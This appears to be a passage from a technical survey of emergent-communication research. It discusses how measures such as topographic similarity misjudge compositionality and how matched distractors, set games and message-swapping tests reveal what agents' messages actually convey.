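| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Tree reconstruction error | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 1.00 |

The fourth premise therefore holds for all five measures. Both kinds of disentanglement and tree reconstruction error give the colour-only language a perfect score. Topographic similarity and adjusted mutual information give it a middling score, which a researcher could easily mistake for a sign of partial composition.

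### When variation hides the structure

The language with synonyms has words for both attributes, but its topographic similarity is 0.58, the same as the colour-only language's.

The scores match because two objects of the same colour now share a colour word only half the time. On average, nine of the 18 pairs that differ in one attribute have messages one edit apart. The other nine have messages two edits apart, as do all the pairs that differ in both attributes. In the colour-only language, the 18 pairs also split into nine and nine. If each object kept one randomly chosen message, the score could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. With four words for every value, the score for the average split would fall to about 0.38. Random word order without synonyms would also give 0.58.

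Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith argued in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023) that this happens to languages that agents invent. They say that the usual measures detect regularity rather than compositionality, and that natural languages are compositional without being very regular. The paper is also a chapter of Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*.

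Four scores each measure a different kind of variation in the messages, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four are calculated from a table of how likely each symbol is in each position, given one part of the meaning.

- Synonymy is high if many different symbols can express the same value. For each value, it is the entropy of the symbols in the most predictable position, divided by the highest possible entropy.
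- Homonymy is the reverse, and is high if one symbol can stand for many values.
- Word-order freedom is high if no position is reliably used for a given attribute. It averages the entropy in each position over all values of the attribute and takes the lowest average.
- Entanglement is high if the same positions convey two attributes. It compares the average entropies for the two attributes, position by position.

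Conklin and Smith applied these measures to a reconstruction game. The sender described sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", built from 25 possible subjects, verbs and objects. Its messages had up to six symbols from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith trained networks of three sizes, 20 times each. One test used a random sample of unseen sentences, and a harder one used sentences chosen because they combined familiar parts in ways that differed more from training.

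| Network | Random test | Harder test | Average variation | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 97.5% | 72.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 97.7% | 82.1% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Large | 97.5% | 81.3% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Larger networks developed more variable languages and scored lower on both traditional measures, but they were no less accurate. Low scores therefore probably don't mean that agents cannot combine parts. Agents with more capacity may be able to handle more ways of expressing the same thing. Conklin and Smith built a perfectly regular language for comparison, and it scored only 0.62 on topographic similarity, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a language is irregular.

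In the small networks, more regular languages did better on the harder test early in training, but the relationship faded as training continued. Conklin and Smith conclude that a language has to be more regular than a random one to generalise, but does not have to be as regular as possible. None of their languages came close to maximum regularity, so they leave open whether regularity would matter again near that extreme.

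Conklin and Smith also examined the small network's language with the freest word order, which had a topographic similarity of only 0.28. Verbs usually came at the beginning of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end, although the words for individual subjects, verbs and objects sometimes varied. This order is better evidence that the messages have parts than accuracy on new examples alone, from which Conklin and Smith otherwise infer compositionality. Chaabouni and colleagues had interpreted similar results as generalisation without compositionality. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, agrees with Conklin and Smith and concludes that neural agents probably never differed from humans in this respect. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which small recurrent networks and GPT-3 both learned languages better, and generalised better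 from them, when the languages were more structured.

The new measures of synonymy and word-order freedom can fail to distinguish the two properties. The toy language with synonyms has a fixed word order but scores 0.28 on both, because both measures respond to how unpredictable the symbols are. In the agents' languages, too, the two scores never differed by more than 0.03 on average.

More importantly for referential games, a missing word can look like a synonym. In the colour-only language, a sphere may get the message *a*, *b* or *c*, and the synonymy measure counts these as three words for "sphere". If both toy languages have an alphabet of twelve symbols, the colour-only language scores 0.22 for synonymy and the language with real synonyms scores 0.28. Conklin and Smith largely avoided this confusion because their receivers had to reconstruct every part of the sentence. In a referential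 game with random distractors, a researcher might attribute a low structure score to natural variation when the language has no words for shape.

### Scores for each attribute

Researchers can avoid most of these confusions by reporting a separate score for each attribute. Dessí et al. and Ohmer et al. already measured how much their agents' messages conveyed about each one. A later chapter of *Information Structure in Mappings* generalises this by defining regularity for any set of labels as the average reduction in entropy from knowing the label. It applies the measure to words and parts of speech inside language-processing networks, but the same calculation works when the labels are colours and shapes.

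Topographic similarity can also be split by attribute, by correlating the edit distance with whether the colours differ and, separately, with whether the shapes differ. The table gives both kinds of score for the toy languages. A message can convey at most 1.58 bits about either attribute.

| Language | Bits about colour | Bits about shape | Topographic similarity, colour | Topographic similarity, shape |
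|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 1.58 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| One word per object | 1.58 | 1.58 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Colour plus shape | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| With synonyms | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The colour-only language and the language with synonyms had the same overall topographic similarity, but they now look very different. The information scores show whether the messages convey shape at all, and the similarity scores help to distinguish languages with reusable parts from those with a separate word for every object. Researchers would still have to correct the information scores for chance when agents use nearly as many messages as there are images.

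For game D, separate scores for colour and shape would have been much more informative than the single score of 0.06, because the messages conveyed all 2.32 bits about colour and almost nothing about shape. In game A, the single-attribute ceiling rules out a colour-only language, and separate scores would have shown what the agents were conveying instead.

If agents score higher than they could by communicating any one attribute alone, and their messages convey both colour and shape in a regular way, the language has parts that a receiver could recombine. Structure scores describe only the sender's messages, so researchers still need a test such as shuffling symbols to find out whether the receiver recombines those parts.

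## Distractors and inputs chosen so that colour is not enough

Experimenters can stop a colour-only language from scoring well by choosing distractors that share the target's colour. They can also change the pictures so agents can't rely on other easy cues, such as an object's position. Both methods work to some extent, but either can introduce a new shortcut if done carelessly.

### Matched distractors

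A matched distractor shares all the target's attributes except one. If the target is a red sphere, a red box is a colour-matched distractor and a blue sphere is a shape-matched one. Suppose the receiver chooses between two candidates, and a share q of the distractors have the target's colour but another shape, while the rest have another colour. Agents that name only the colour win every round in which the colours differ and half of the rounds in which they match, so their accuracy is

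(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

With eight colours and five shapes, 4 of the 39 other kinds of object share the target's colour. If the distractor is drawn at random from those 39 kinds, it matches the target's colour about 10% of the time, and agents that communicate only colour can reach 94.9% accuracy. If the distractor always matches the target's colour, their accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. But agents could then win every round by naming only the shape, so experimenters need some distractors that match the target's colour and others that match its shape.

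| Distractors | Colour only | Shape only | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random object of another kind | 94.9% | 91.0% | 100% |
| One, always colour-matched | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One, always shape-matched | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| One, half colour-matched and half shape-matched | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Three that form a square with the target | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, the candidates are a red sphere, a red box, a blue sphere and a blue box, so naming only the colour or only the shape leaves two candidates. This is true even if the sender sees all four. If the sender saw only one distractor, and it shared one attribute with the target, the sender could win by naming the other attribute.

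The blue box is necessary because without it, the red sphere would be the only candidate that shares a feature with both of the others, and a receiver could find it without any message. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that there was a similar clue in their game with distractors that tend to occur alongside the target. Early in training, their agents could do better than chance by guessing among the candidates that fitted the same topic.

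Mankewitz and Hawkins (2025), in *Function shapes form*, tested the square on people. They built 16 abstract shapes by combining four top halves with four bottom halves, and had 450 pairs of English speakers describe them to each other by text chat. For some pairs, the four shapes on the screen formed a square. Other pairs saw each half just as often, but no two shapes on a screen shared a half. By the end of the game, 89.7% of descriptions in the first group mentioned both halves, while 69.2% in the second mentioned only one, as in "diamond bottom".

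Winters, Kirby and Smith had already studied how context shapes a language in *Languages adapt to their contextual niche* (2014). Mankewitz and Hawkins add a comparison in which the objects being described have the same structure and only the objects shown alongside them change. Their experiment shows that speakers who can combine words often don't when one word is enough. It does not explain how agents could acquire a compositional language, because the participants already spoke one.

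Some games ask for a yes-or-no judgement about each picture. Suppose half of the pictures are positive, and every negative differs from the positives in exactly one of n attributes, each equally often. If the messages carry k attributes, a receiver that answers "yes" whenever those k match is right about all the positives and k/n of the negatives:

½ × 1 + ½ × k/n = ½ + k/(2n)

A choice between the target and one such distractor gives the same result, because the receiver wins if the message mentions the attribute that differs and guesses otherwise. With colour and shape, naming one attribute gives 75% accuracy. With six attributes, naming one gives 58.3% and naming five gives 91.7%. So adding attributes makes it easier to detect agents that name just one, but harder to detect agents that leave just one out.

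*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) applies the same idea to attributes whose importance changes from round to round. The sender learns which attributes of an object matter. The experimenters create distractors by choosing a random value for one relevant attribute, so leaving any of them out of the message is risky.

### TexRel

Perkins designed the TexRel dataset to discourage agents from naming only one attribute and made every negative picture by changing a single attribute of a positive one.

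The sender sees pictures labelled by whether they fit a concept, and the receiver has to label other pictures. Some concepts require one to three colours, textures or coloured textures to appear in the picture. Others are relations, such as one coloured texture being above another, and have five attributes: two colours, two textures and the relative position. Pictures also contain objects that match nothing in the concept, to discourage the sender from describing everything it sees.

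All the objects are squares that differ in texture instead of outline. Perkins argues that convolutional networks rely more on texture, so they should learn from these images faster. This would also reduce colour's advantage, since a texture covers the whole object as a colour does. However, Hermann and Lampinen found texture harder to recover than shape from image networks, so the change may not help with every network.

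The next table compares the agents' accuracy with the formula, assuming that each attribute is equally likely to be the one that changes. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Concept | Attributes | Naming one | Naming two | Agents, familiar | Agents, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 3 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 69% | 66% |
| Three textures | 3 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 62% | 61% |
| Three coloured textures | 6 | 58.3% | 66.7% | 59% | 56% |
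| Relation | 5 | 60% | 70% | 59% | 58% |

The agents did about as well as they could have by naming one attribute. Their messages suggest a consistent but very coarse code, rather than one that conveyed several attributes unreliably. In one set of runs on relations, where accuracy was 67%, two examples of the same concept got the same message 99% of the time, but two examples with the same message were about the same concept only 3% of the time.

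Perkins's best pair of networks reached 68% on familiar relations, close to the figure for naming two attributes. When Perkins trained networks separately with the right answers, one sender scored 99% on familiar relations and one receiver scored 100%, so the networks could perceive more than they communicated. The same two designs scored 63% when they had to invent a language together. Matched negatives had removed most of the reward for naming one attribute, but the agents still didn't learn to name every attribute.

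For concepts about colours or textures alone, Perkins held out entire colours or textures, which tests whether agents can handle new values. Only the coloured textures and relations test new combinations of familiar values. Accuracy on these fell by between one and three points, and one would expect such a small drop from agents that name a single attribute.

Perkins also compared TexRel with ShapeWorld's pictures of relations between solid shapes. With the same code, agents scored between 51% and 53% on ShapeWorld's test pictures. TexRel has 100,000 training examples with 256 pictures each, and this version of ShapeWorld has 9,000 with six each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of textures.

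TexRel was also meant to test whether more attributes lead to more compositional languages. With ten colours and ten textures, agents need 20 words if they name colour and texture separately, and 100 if each combination has its own word. With five attributes of ten values each, those numbers rise to 50 and 100,000. Perkins expected that adding attributes would make memorising impractical and raise topographic similarity.

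Topographic similarity fell as the concept included more objects and as each attribute had more values. Accuracy on held-out objects rose with the number of values, so the two supposed signs of composition moved in opposite directions. Perkins suspects that the similarity measure is at fault. When agents communicate only a single colour, any two different meanings are equally far apart. Agents with three colours got a perfect similarity score, although a message for one colour has nothing to combine. With more colours, the distances between messages varied more and the score dropped, even though the task was still to name one colour.

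In other TexRel results too, better structure scores did not come with higher accuracy. Training on simpler concepts as well as relations raised topographic similarity on held-out relations from 0.11 to about 0.4, but accuracy did not improve. Perkins also repeated Andreas's experiment on tree reconstruction error, with 100 runs on images. Languages with lower error again had a smaller gap between accuracy on familiar and held-out objects, but they were also less accurate on held-out objects and tended to use one message for many concepts.

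### Changing what the agents see

Even with matched distractors, agents can communicate about position or individual pixels, so many experimenters also show the sender and receiver different pictures of the target.

Rodríguez Luna, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, compared several ways of doing this. Their pictures contained one circle, square or triangle, in one of three colours and two sizes, somewhere on a three-by-three grid. The receiver chose among four candidates, with random distractors. There were four versions of the game:

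- Both agents saw the same picture of the target.
- The target was in a different position in the receiver's picture.
- The receiver's picture was noticeably brighter or darker than the sender's.
- The agents saw the same picture, but some shapes were commoner than others, and each shape came in some colours more often than in others.

To find out what the messages conveyed, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each attribute from them. They also retrained the agents without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, and tested them on those objects. The figures are averages of three runs.

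| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy, unseen objects | Shape predicted | Colour predicted | Size predicted | Row predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picture | 99% | 60% | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% |
| Different position | 91% | 33% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Different brightness | 99% | 71% | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Uneven frequencies | 99% | 46% | 80% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

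When both agents saw the same picture, their messages were mostly about position. Changing the position removed that information and made the agents convey colour, size and shape. The formula for the single-attribute ceiling gives a win rate in these rounds of 77.7% for naming colour and size, and 92.0% for naming all three attributes. The agents won 91%, which is good evidence that they conveyed shape as well.

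Yet the same version did worst on unseen objects. The agents won 33% of those rounds, when they could have won 60.2% with a colour-only language. They had apparently learned a code for familiar combinations that they could not extend to new ones. The game had only 18 kinds of object, and Chaabouni and colleagues later found that agents generalise poorly when there are few possible objects. Changing the pictures can thus make agents communicate about the right attributes without making them compose.

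The best result on unseen objects, 71%, came from agents whose pictures differed in brightness. This score provides little evidence that the agents combined a familiar colour with a familiar shape, because they conveyed position perfectly, and naming only the row and column would win 84.5% of rounds, whatever the object. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues, however, take the score as a sign of better generalisation. It fell to 33% when they added a penalty for long messages, and they could not explain the drop.

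In the version with uneven frequencies, the messages seemed to convey every attribute well. This may be partly because common values are easier to guess. If most circles are red, for example, a network that can identify circles will often get the colour right too.

Other experiments change the pictures. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) adds noise to the sender's picture or rotates it, to stop agents from agreeing on messages that identify pictures by their exact pixels. Ohmer and colleagues let the floor colour, wall colour and orientation differ between the agents' pictures. *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023) lets the experimenter choose one property that may differ while the object still counts as the same.

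Agents that see different pictures may still rely on colour, as in game C, so experimenters can also use matched distractors. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) does both with pictures of letters and digits in various arrangements. The receiver's picture of the target keeps all the spatial relations but changes in other ways. Each distractor looks very similar but breaks at least one relation.

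### Checking what the messages carry

Even in a well-designed game, a sender may convey information that the receiver ignores. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages carry information, from positive listening, where messages affect what the receiver does. It recommends testing for positive listening by altering messages and observing the effect.

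The simplest alteration is to remove the message. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) replaces messages with silence, or with another symbol from the same sender, and measures how accurately the receiver can still tell its partner's state. Silence can be misleading because a receiver that has never encountered it may respond erratically. Using real messages from other rounds avoids this problem. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) takes situations in which the sender produced a certain message, replaces that message with a shuffled one, and measures how much the probability of the receiver's action changes. It warns that an effect does not establish that the symbol has a meaning people would recognise. A language that described only colour would also produce a large effect.

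Altering messages after training shows whether a receiver relies on them, but not how well it could have performed without them. A receiver that has learned to rely on messages will follow a wrong one even if the pictures contain a clue to the target. To find such clues, researchers need to train a receiver on uninformative messages, as in Künkele and Dobnik's random-message baseline.

Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, use uninformative messages for another purpose. They train an image generator to redraw photographs from the agents' messages and compare the results with the originals. On one measure of similarity, the redrawn pictures scored 0.247 with the agents' messages, 0.022 with random messages, 0.031 with the same message for every photograph and 0.438 with captions written by people. The agents' messages therefore contained visual information that a system other than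 the receiver could recover, although Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that the score doesn't show which information.

Researchers can test whether a symbol means "red" by swapping it for another. In the toy language with colour plus shape, *ax* means a red sphere, and replacing *a* with *b*, the symbol for green, gives *bx*. If the candidates are a red sphere, a green sphere, a red box and a green box, a receiver that uses both symbols should choose the green sphere, while one that uses only the colour symbol will choose either green object. This test works best if the receiver has never encountered *bx*, since otherwise it may have memorised the whole message.

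Several experiments come close to this test. Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled symbols between messages. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, a receiver had to judge whether one ball's elasticity was greater than another's friction, using one message about each ball. The researchers blanked one message position at a time and found that the receiver relied on the position for elasticity in the first message and the position for friction in the second. In the game about a professor's clothes, Freeborn replaced the signal for "red" with a new one after 50,000 rounds, which showed that the receiver reads signals only in pairs.

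When agents fail on unseen combinations, the problem may be in the messages or in how the receiver interprets them. Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate the two mathematically. In a reconstruction game, the training loss for objects X and messages M is

L = H(X | M) + E[D(best receiver ‖ actual receiver)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the object that remains even when a receiver interprets the messages as well as possible. The second measures how far the actual receiver's interpretation is from that ideal. In the toy colour-only language, each message fits three shapes, so the first term is 1.58 bits and no receiver can reduce it. When messages give both colour and shape, the first term is zero, so any failure must come from the receiver.

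Rita and colleagues estimate the two terms by stopping the sender from learning and training a new receiver on its messages. Their agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects with six attributes of ten values each. The main problem was that the agents adapted to each other too closely on the training objects. When the researchers prevented this, the languages became more structured and generalised better. Their mathematical result also extends to referential games, so researchers could use new receivers to find out whether the messages lack information about shape or the original receiver ignores it.

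Finally, researchers can report accuracy separately for each kind of distractor. Omoto and Taniguchi tested the same receiver and messages with random photographs as distractors and with the photographs most similar to the target. With 32 candidates, accuracy was 98.8% for random distractors and 71.4% for similar ones. With 100 candidates, it was 96.6% and 63.8%. Reporting only the random condition would make the language seem much more precise than it is. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* likewise defines four levels of difficulty, ranging from unrelated distractors to ones closely related to the target.

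*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found an even larger difference in a system that describes a language model's internal activity in English. One network writes the description and another rebuilds the activity from it. With the second network as judge, a true description beat descriptions of other activity in all 320 comparisons, but it won only 60.2% of the time against false descriptions that differed in a single claim (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). The system was trained by reconstruction, so such training does not guarantee that messages include every detail either.

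### A worked test

The five toy languages show what such a test can reveal. Suppose the agents train on every object in the grid of three colours and three shapes except the red sphere. They then play rounds with new pictures and two candidates of different kinds. A random distractor is equally likely to be any of the other eight objects.

The table assumes that agents recognise colours and shapes perfectly. It also assumes that receivers of the two languages with separate words for colour and shape have learned those words individually, and that a receiver guesses if it cannot interpret a message.

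| Language | Seen, random | Seen, colour-matched | Seen, shape-matched | Unseen, random | Unseen, colour-matched | Unseen, shape-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 87.5% | 50% | 100% | 87.5% | 50% | 100% |
| One word per object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour plus shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
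| One message per image | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the distractors are the same colour as the target, agents with a colour-only language fail even on familiar objects. Agents with one word per object fail on the unseen object. Agents whose language numbers the images would score 100% on pictures from training, but they fail on new ones. The last two languages, with and without synonyms, both pass. The test does not distinguish between them, which is appropriate because both let agents recombine words.

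Twenty rounds are enough to distinguish 50% accuracy from 100%, because a receiver that guesses gets at least 15 of them right only about once in 50 attempts. But a network may have a fixed preference instead of guessing. If it always picks spheres over boxes when it receives "red", it will win every round with a red sphere as the target and a red box as the distractor. Researchers should therefore also test it with the two roles swapped and average the results, which gives 50% for any such preference.

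Agents with one word per object may also do better than the table suggests. A sender that sees its first red sphere will probably send the word for a similar object, such as a red box. Suppose the receiver then picks the candidate that looks more like a red box, giving colour priority over shape. It will choose correctly against all six distractors of other colours, guess when the distractor is the red cylinder, and choose wrongly when it is the red box. Its accuracy will be 81.3% with random distractors, which could be mistaken for good generalisation, but 25% with colour-matched distractors.

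A receiver could also succeed by elimination. To prevent this, researchers can hold out all four combinations of two colours and two shapes from training, then use them as the candidates. On the grid of eight colours and five shapes, they might hold out the red sphere, red box, blue sphere and blue box. The agents would still see red on three other shapes and spheres in six other colours. If each of the four objects is the target equally often, agents that combine colour and shape can score 100%, while agents that name only one attribute score 50%. Elimination gives only 25%, because the receiver has not learned a message for any of the candidates.

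Agents with a memorised code can still pass the test if their networks happen to interpolate. The sender may give similar pictures similar messages, so that a new red sphere gets a message between those for other red things and those for other spheres. If the receiver interpolates in the same way, the agents can win every round without a separate word for red or for sphere. This may have helped some of Denamganaï and Walker's agents with the pictures of hearts.

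Accuracy cannot distinguish interpolation from composition, however carefully researchers choose the distractors. Swapping symbols can help, because replacing the word that supposedly means red should have a predictable effect only if part of the message carries that meaning. If the effect is not predictable, the language may still have words whose form depends on their neighbours, and researchers would have to check for this before concluding that the agents had interpolated.

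## Games about sets, several targets and relations

With matched distractors, a sender that leaves out an attribute can lose the round, but it never needs a word for one attribute alone. If the target is a blue circle, a message meaning "blue circle" always works at least as well as one meaning "blue". Agents with a separate word for every object can therefore win every round with familiar objects, whatever the distractors. Some researchers have instead changed what the sender must communicate, either by showing it several targets at once or by making the relation between objects matter.

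According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a game with one target can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". This claim is slightly too strong, because researchers can compare messages across rounds. If a sender uses the same message for blue circles and blue squares, it is not naming the shape. But in a game with one target, a sender that names both attributes never has a reason to say "blue" alone.

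If the targets are a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, and the distractors have other colours, the sender needs a word for blue. Agents with one word per object have no message for this set, because the word for "blue circle" would leave out the other two targets. In another round, the targets might be circles of several colours, which requires a word for circle. Agents that have both words can combine them when all the targets are blue circles, although they could also invent a third word for that concept.

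Larger sets make misunderstanding less likely. If five shapes are equally common, two blue targets will have the same shape in one round in five, but ten will all have the same shape in only about one round in two million.

### Three games about red triangles

Mu and Goodman compared three games. In each one, the student sees ten targets and ten distractors and judges every picture separately.

- In the reference game, the ten targets are copies of one picture, and the teacher sees the same pictures as the student.
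- In the set-reference game, the targets are different pictures that fit one concept, such as ten different red triangles. Both agents still see the same pictures.
- In the concept game, the teacher and the student see different pictures of the same concept.

The teacher's image network turns each picture into a vector. The teacher averages the target vectors and, separately, the distractor vectors, and a recurrent network writes a message based on the two averages. Messages have up to five symbols from an alphabet of 14. The alphabet is large enough to have one symbol for each of the five shapes and six colours, plus "and", "or" and "not". Five symbols are enough for the longest descriptions, such as "not red and not circle".

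The reference game covers only the 30 combinations of one colour and one shape. The other two games use 312 concepts, including "blue", "not grey", "red or blue" and "red and not triangle". Many of these make sense only for sets, since no single object could show that a message means "red or blue". In every game, Mu and Goodman held out 20% of the concepts for testing. They also ran the games on photographs of birds, with five targets per round, and tested the agents on species not used in training.

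| Pictures | Game | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Variety of messages per concept (bits) | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set reference | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set reference | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
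| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

Agents were less accurate in the concept game than in the reference game, but their messages were more structured. The messages for any one concept were about as varied as five equally likely messages would be in the concept game, compared with 160 in the reference game. An ordinary reference game with one target and ten distractors gave similar scores to the version with ten copies of the target, so that unusual format does not explain the reference game's result.

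The concept game's 75% accuracy on unseen concepts is not good evidence of composition, because it is below the colour-only score. Its adjusted mutual information of 0.66 is not good evidence either, because a language with a separate word for every concept would score 1. Accuracy was lower on unseen concepts than on familiar ones, which suggests that the agents may have learned some concepts as wholes.

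When Mu and Goodman trained a student on the correct descriptions, such as "red and not triangle", it was right 99.8% of the time on both familiar and unseen concepts. The judgement itself was therefore not too hard for the student, and its network could recombine words when the language was regular. There was less room for improvement with birds, where students trained on descriptions written by people scored 79% on familiar species and 71% on unseen ones, slightly less than the agents did with their own language.

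### Moving agents between games

Mu and Goodman then tested each pair of agents on the games it had not trained on. The table gives accuracy with the shapes, averaged over familiar and unseen concepts. For agents trained on the reference game, the tests used only the 30 combinations of colour and shape they knew from that game.

| Training | Reference | Set reference | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
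| Reference | 98% | 56% | 50% |
| Set reference | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Concept | 83% | 83% | 82% |

Agents trained on the reference game fell to chance accuracy when the teacher and the student saw different red triangles. Even a language that named only colour would have scored 83% on these rounds, so the agents were probably not naming the colour. Mu and Goodman conclude that the agents relied on accidental patterns in the pictures. But these teachers had always averaged ten identical vectors before, so part of the drop may have come from averaging ten different ones.

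In the set-reference game, both agents see the same pictures, so they could use a similar shortcut by agreeing on some detail of the pictures. Agents trained on shapes kept an accuracy of 90% when the two agents saw different pictures, so they did not depend on such details. With birds, accuracy fell from 84% to 75%, so those agents did depend on them to some extent.

The reference game also allows a fairer comparison of the three languages, because it tests all of them on the same 30 combinations. Adjusted mutual information was 0.04 for agents trained on the reference game, 0.43 for those trained on the set-reference game and 0.60 for those trained on the concept game. Topographic similarity, in the same order, was 0.00, 0.42 and 0.63. Training on sets produced more orderly messages.

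However, a colour-only language would score 0.53 and 0.60 on these two measures, and its accuracy would be 83% if the distractors followed the same rules as in the other games. The agents from the concept game scored 0.60 and 0.63, with 83% accuracy, so their results on simple combinations are hard to distinguish from those of agents that name only the colour. In their own game, they must have conveyed more than colour, because they reached 88% accuracy on familiar concepts. The agents from the set-reference game were right 91% of the time on the simple combinations, so they must have conveyed shape as well as colour.

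Mu and Goodman also varied the number of targets, from one to ten for shapes and from one to five for birds. Topographic similarity rose with the number of targets in all four comparisons, whether or not the agents saw the same pictures, with rank correlations between 0.39 and 0.90. With only one target, giving the agents different pictures made the language more orderly for birds but not for shapes.

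Agents can still rely on colour alone in a set game, as the early plateau at 83% showed. Using only matched distractors would lower the colour-only score for "red triangle" to 75%.

In Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues' *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies*, the targets share many attributes in some rounds and few in others. The agents generalised to levels of detail not seen in training. Agents that always named the same attribute would do badly in this game, because their messages would be too vague for the specific concepts and, for many of the general ones, would name an attribute the targets don't share.

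### Looking for "and", "or" and "not"

English can join "red" and "triangle" with "and", and the same word works for any other pair of concepts. Mu and Goodman looked for a similar rule in their agents' messages. Their method has three steps:

1. For each of the 11 colours and shapes, train a small language model to imitate the teacher's messages for it.
2. Train another network to take a message for "red" and a message for "triangle" and produce the teacher's message for "red and triangle". Train it on many such pairs, and train similar networks for "or" and "not".
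3. Use these networks to write messages for pairs of concepts that they have not trained on, and see whether the student understands them.

Unlike tree reconstruction error, the method starts from real messages for "red" and "triangle". A reference game has no such messages, because every target has both a colour and a shape. The table shows the student's accuracy on the new pairs.

| Source of the message | Set reference | Concept |
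|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 86% | 84% |
| The learned rule | 65% | 70% |
| The teacher's message for the most similar concept | 56% | 56% |
| A random message from the teacher | 50% | 50% |

The learned rules did better than the two simpler methods, so the messages had some reusable structure. The rules did much worse than the teacher, either because the method failed to find the right rule or because the teacher's language did not have one. On pairs from training, the rules reached 81% and 82%, which suggests that they had partly memorised those pairs.

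A score of 70% in the comparison with the most similar concept doesn't establish that the rule for "and" combined its two inputs. Mu and Goodman measured similarity by how many words of the description would have to change. By this count, "red and square" and "red or triangle" are both closer to "red and triangle" than "red" is. But a rule that ignored "triangle" and repeated the message for "red" could score up to 83% in this comparison.

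The method could not test "not" properly. The network had only about ten negated concepts to learn from, and it failed to generalise even when Mu and Goodman replaced the agents' messages with perfectly regular descriptions.

Individual messages show how irregular the language was. One teacher's messages for yellow triangles combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle". Its messages for green triangles contained symbols from "green" but none from "triangle". Students judged more than 90% of the pictures correctly in both cases. They could not have done this from the colour alone, so the messages for green triangles must also have conveyed the shape, using different symbols.

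### Learning words first and phrases later

Carmeli and colleagues argue that agents must learn to break objects down into concepts before they can combine words to describe them. They train the agents in two steps. In the first, called Decompose, all the targets in a round share one concept, such as "blue". In the second, called Compose, the targets share a combination of concepts, such as "blue triangle", and the sender must describe it with the words from the first step. In the main experiments, the sender sees 20 targets and no distractors. The receiver must pick out one target from among 20 distractors, so chance is about 5%.

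The words come from a codebook, a list of vectors that the agents adjust during training. The sender averages the vectors of its targets. If the targets are blue objects of different shapes, the average should mostly reflect their shared colour. In the first step, the sender transmits the codebook vector closest to this average. In the second, it transmits the two closest for a two-word phrase, the four closest for a four-word phrase, and so on. The receiver gets the vectors themselves, but the messages are still discrete because the sender can choose only from a short list.

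The agents minimise

L = L_task + ‖sg[z] − w‖² + ‖z − sg[w]‖²

where z is the sender's vector, w is the nearest word in the codebook, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. L_task measures how badly the receiver does. The middle term moves the word towards the sender's vector, and the last term moves the sender's vector towards the word.

Carmeli and colleagues used five datasets:

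- Thing: lists of five attributes with ten values each, without images.
- Shape: images of single objects that vary in shape, colour, horizontal position and vertical position, with four words per message.
- MNIST: pairs of handwritten digits.
- COCO: photographs of everyday scenes, in which the agents must name two objects.
- QRC: the same information as in Thing, but encoded as QR codes.

No phrase in the test had appeared in the Compose step. To measure compositionality, the researchers paired each word with one concept, using the best-fitting set of pairs, and calculated how often the words matched their concepts. The table gives accuracy, then this word-match score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

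| Dataset | Both steps | Decompose only | Compose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 25%, 0.25 |
| Shape | 99%, 1.00 | 81%, 1.00 | 26%, 0.47 |
| MNIST | 81%, 0.95 | 89%, 0.96 | 41%, 0.58 |
| COCO | 65%, 0.64 | – | 63%, 0.58 |
| QRC | 95%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 98%, 0.17 |

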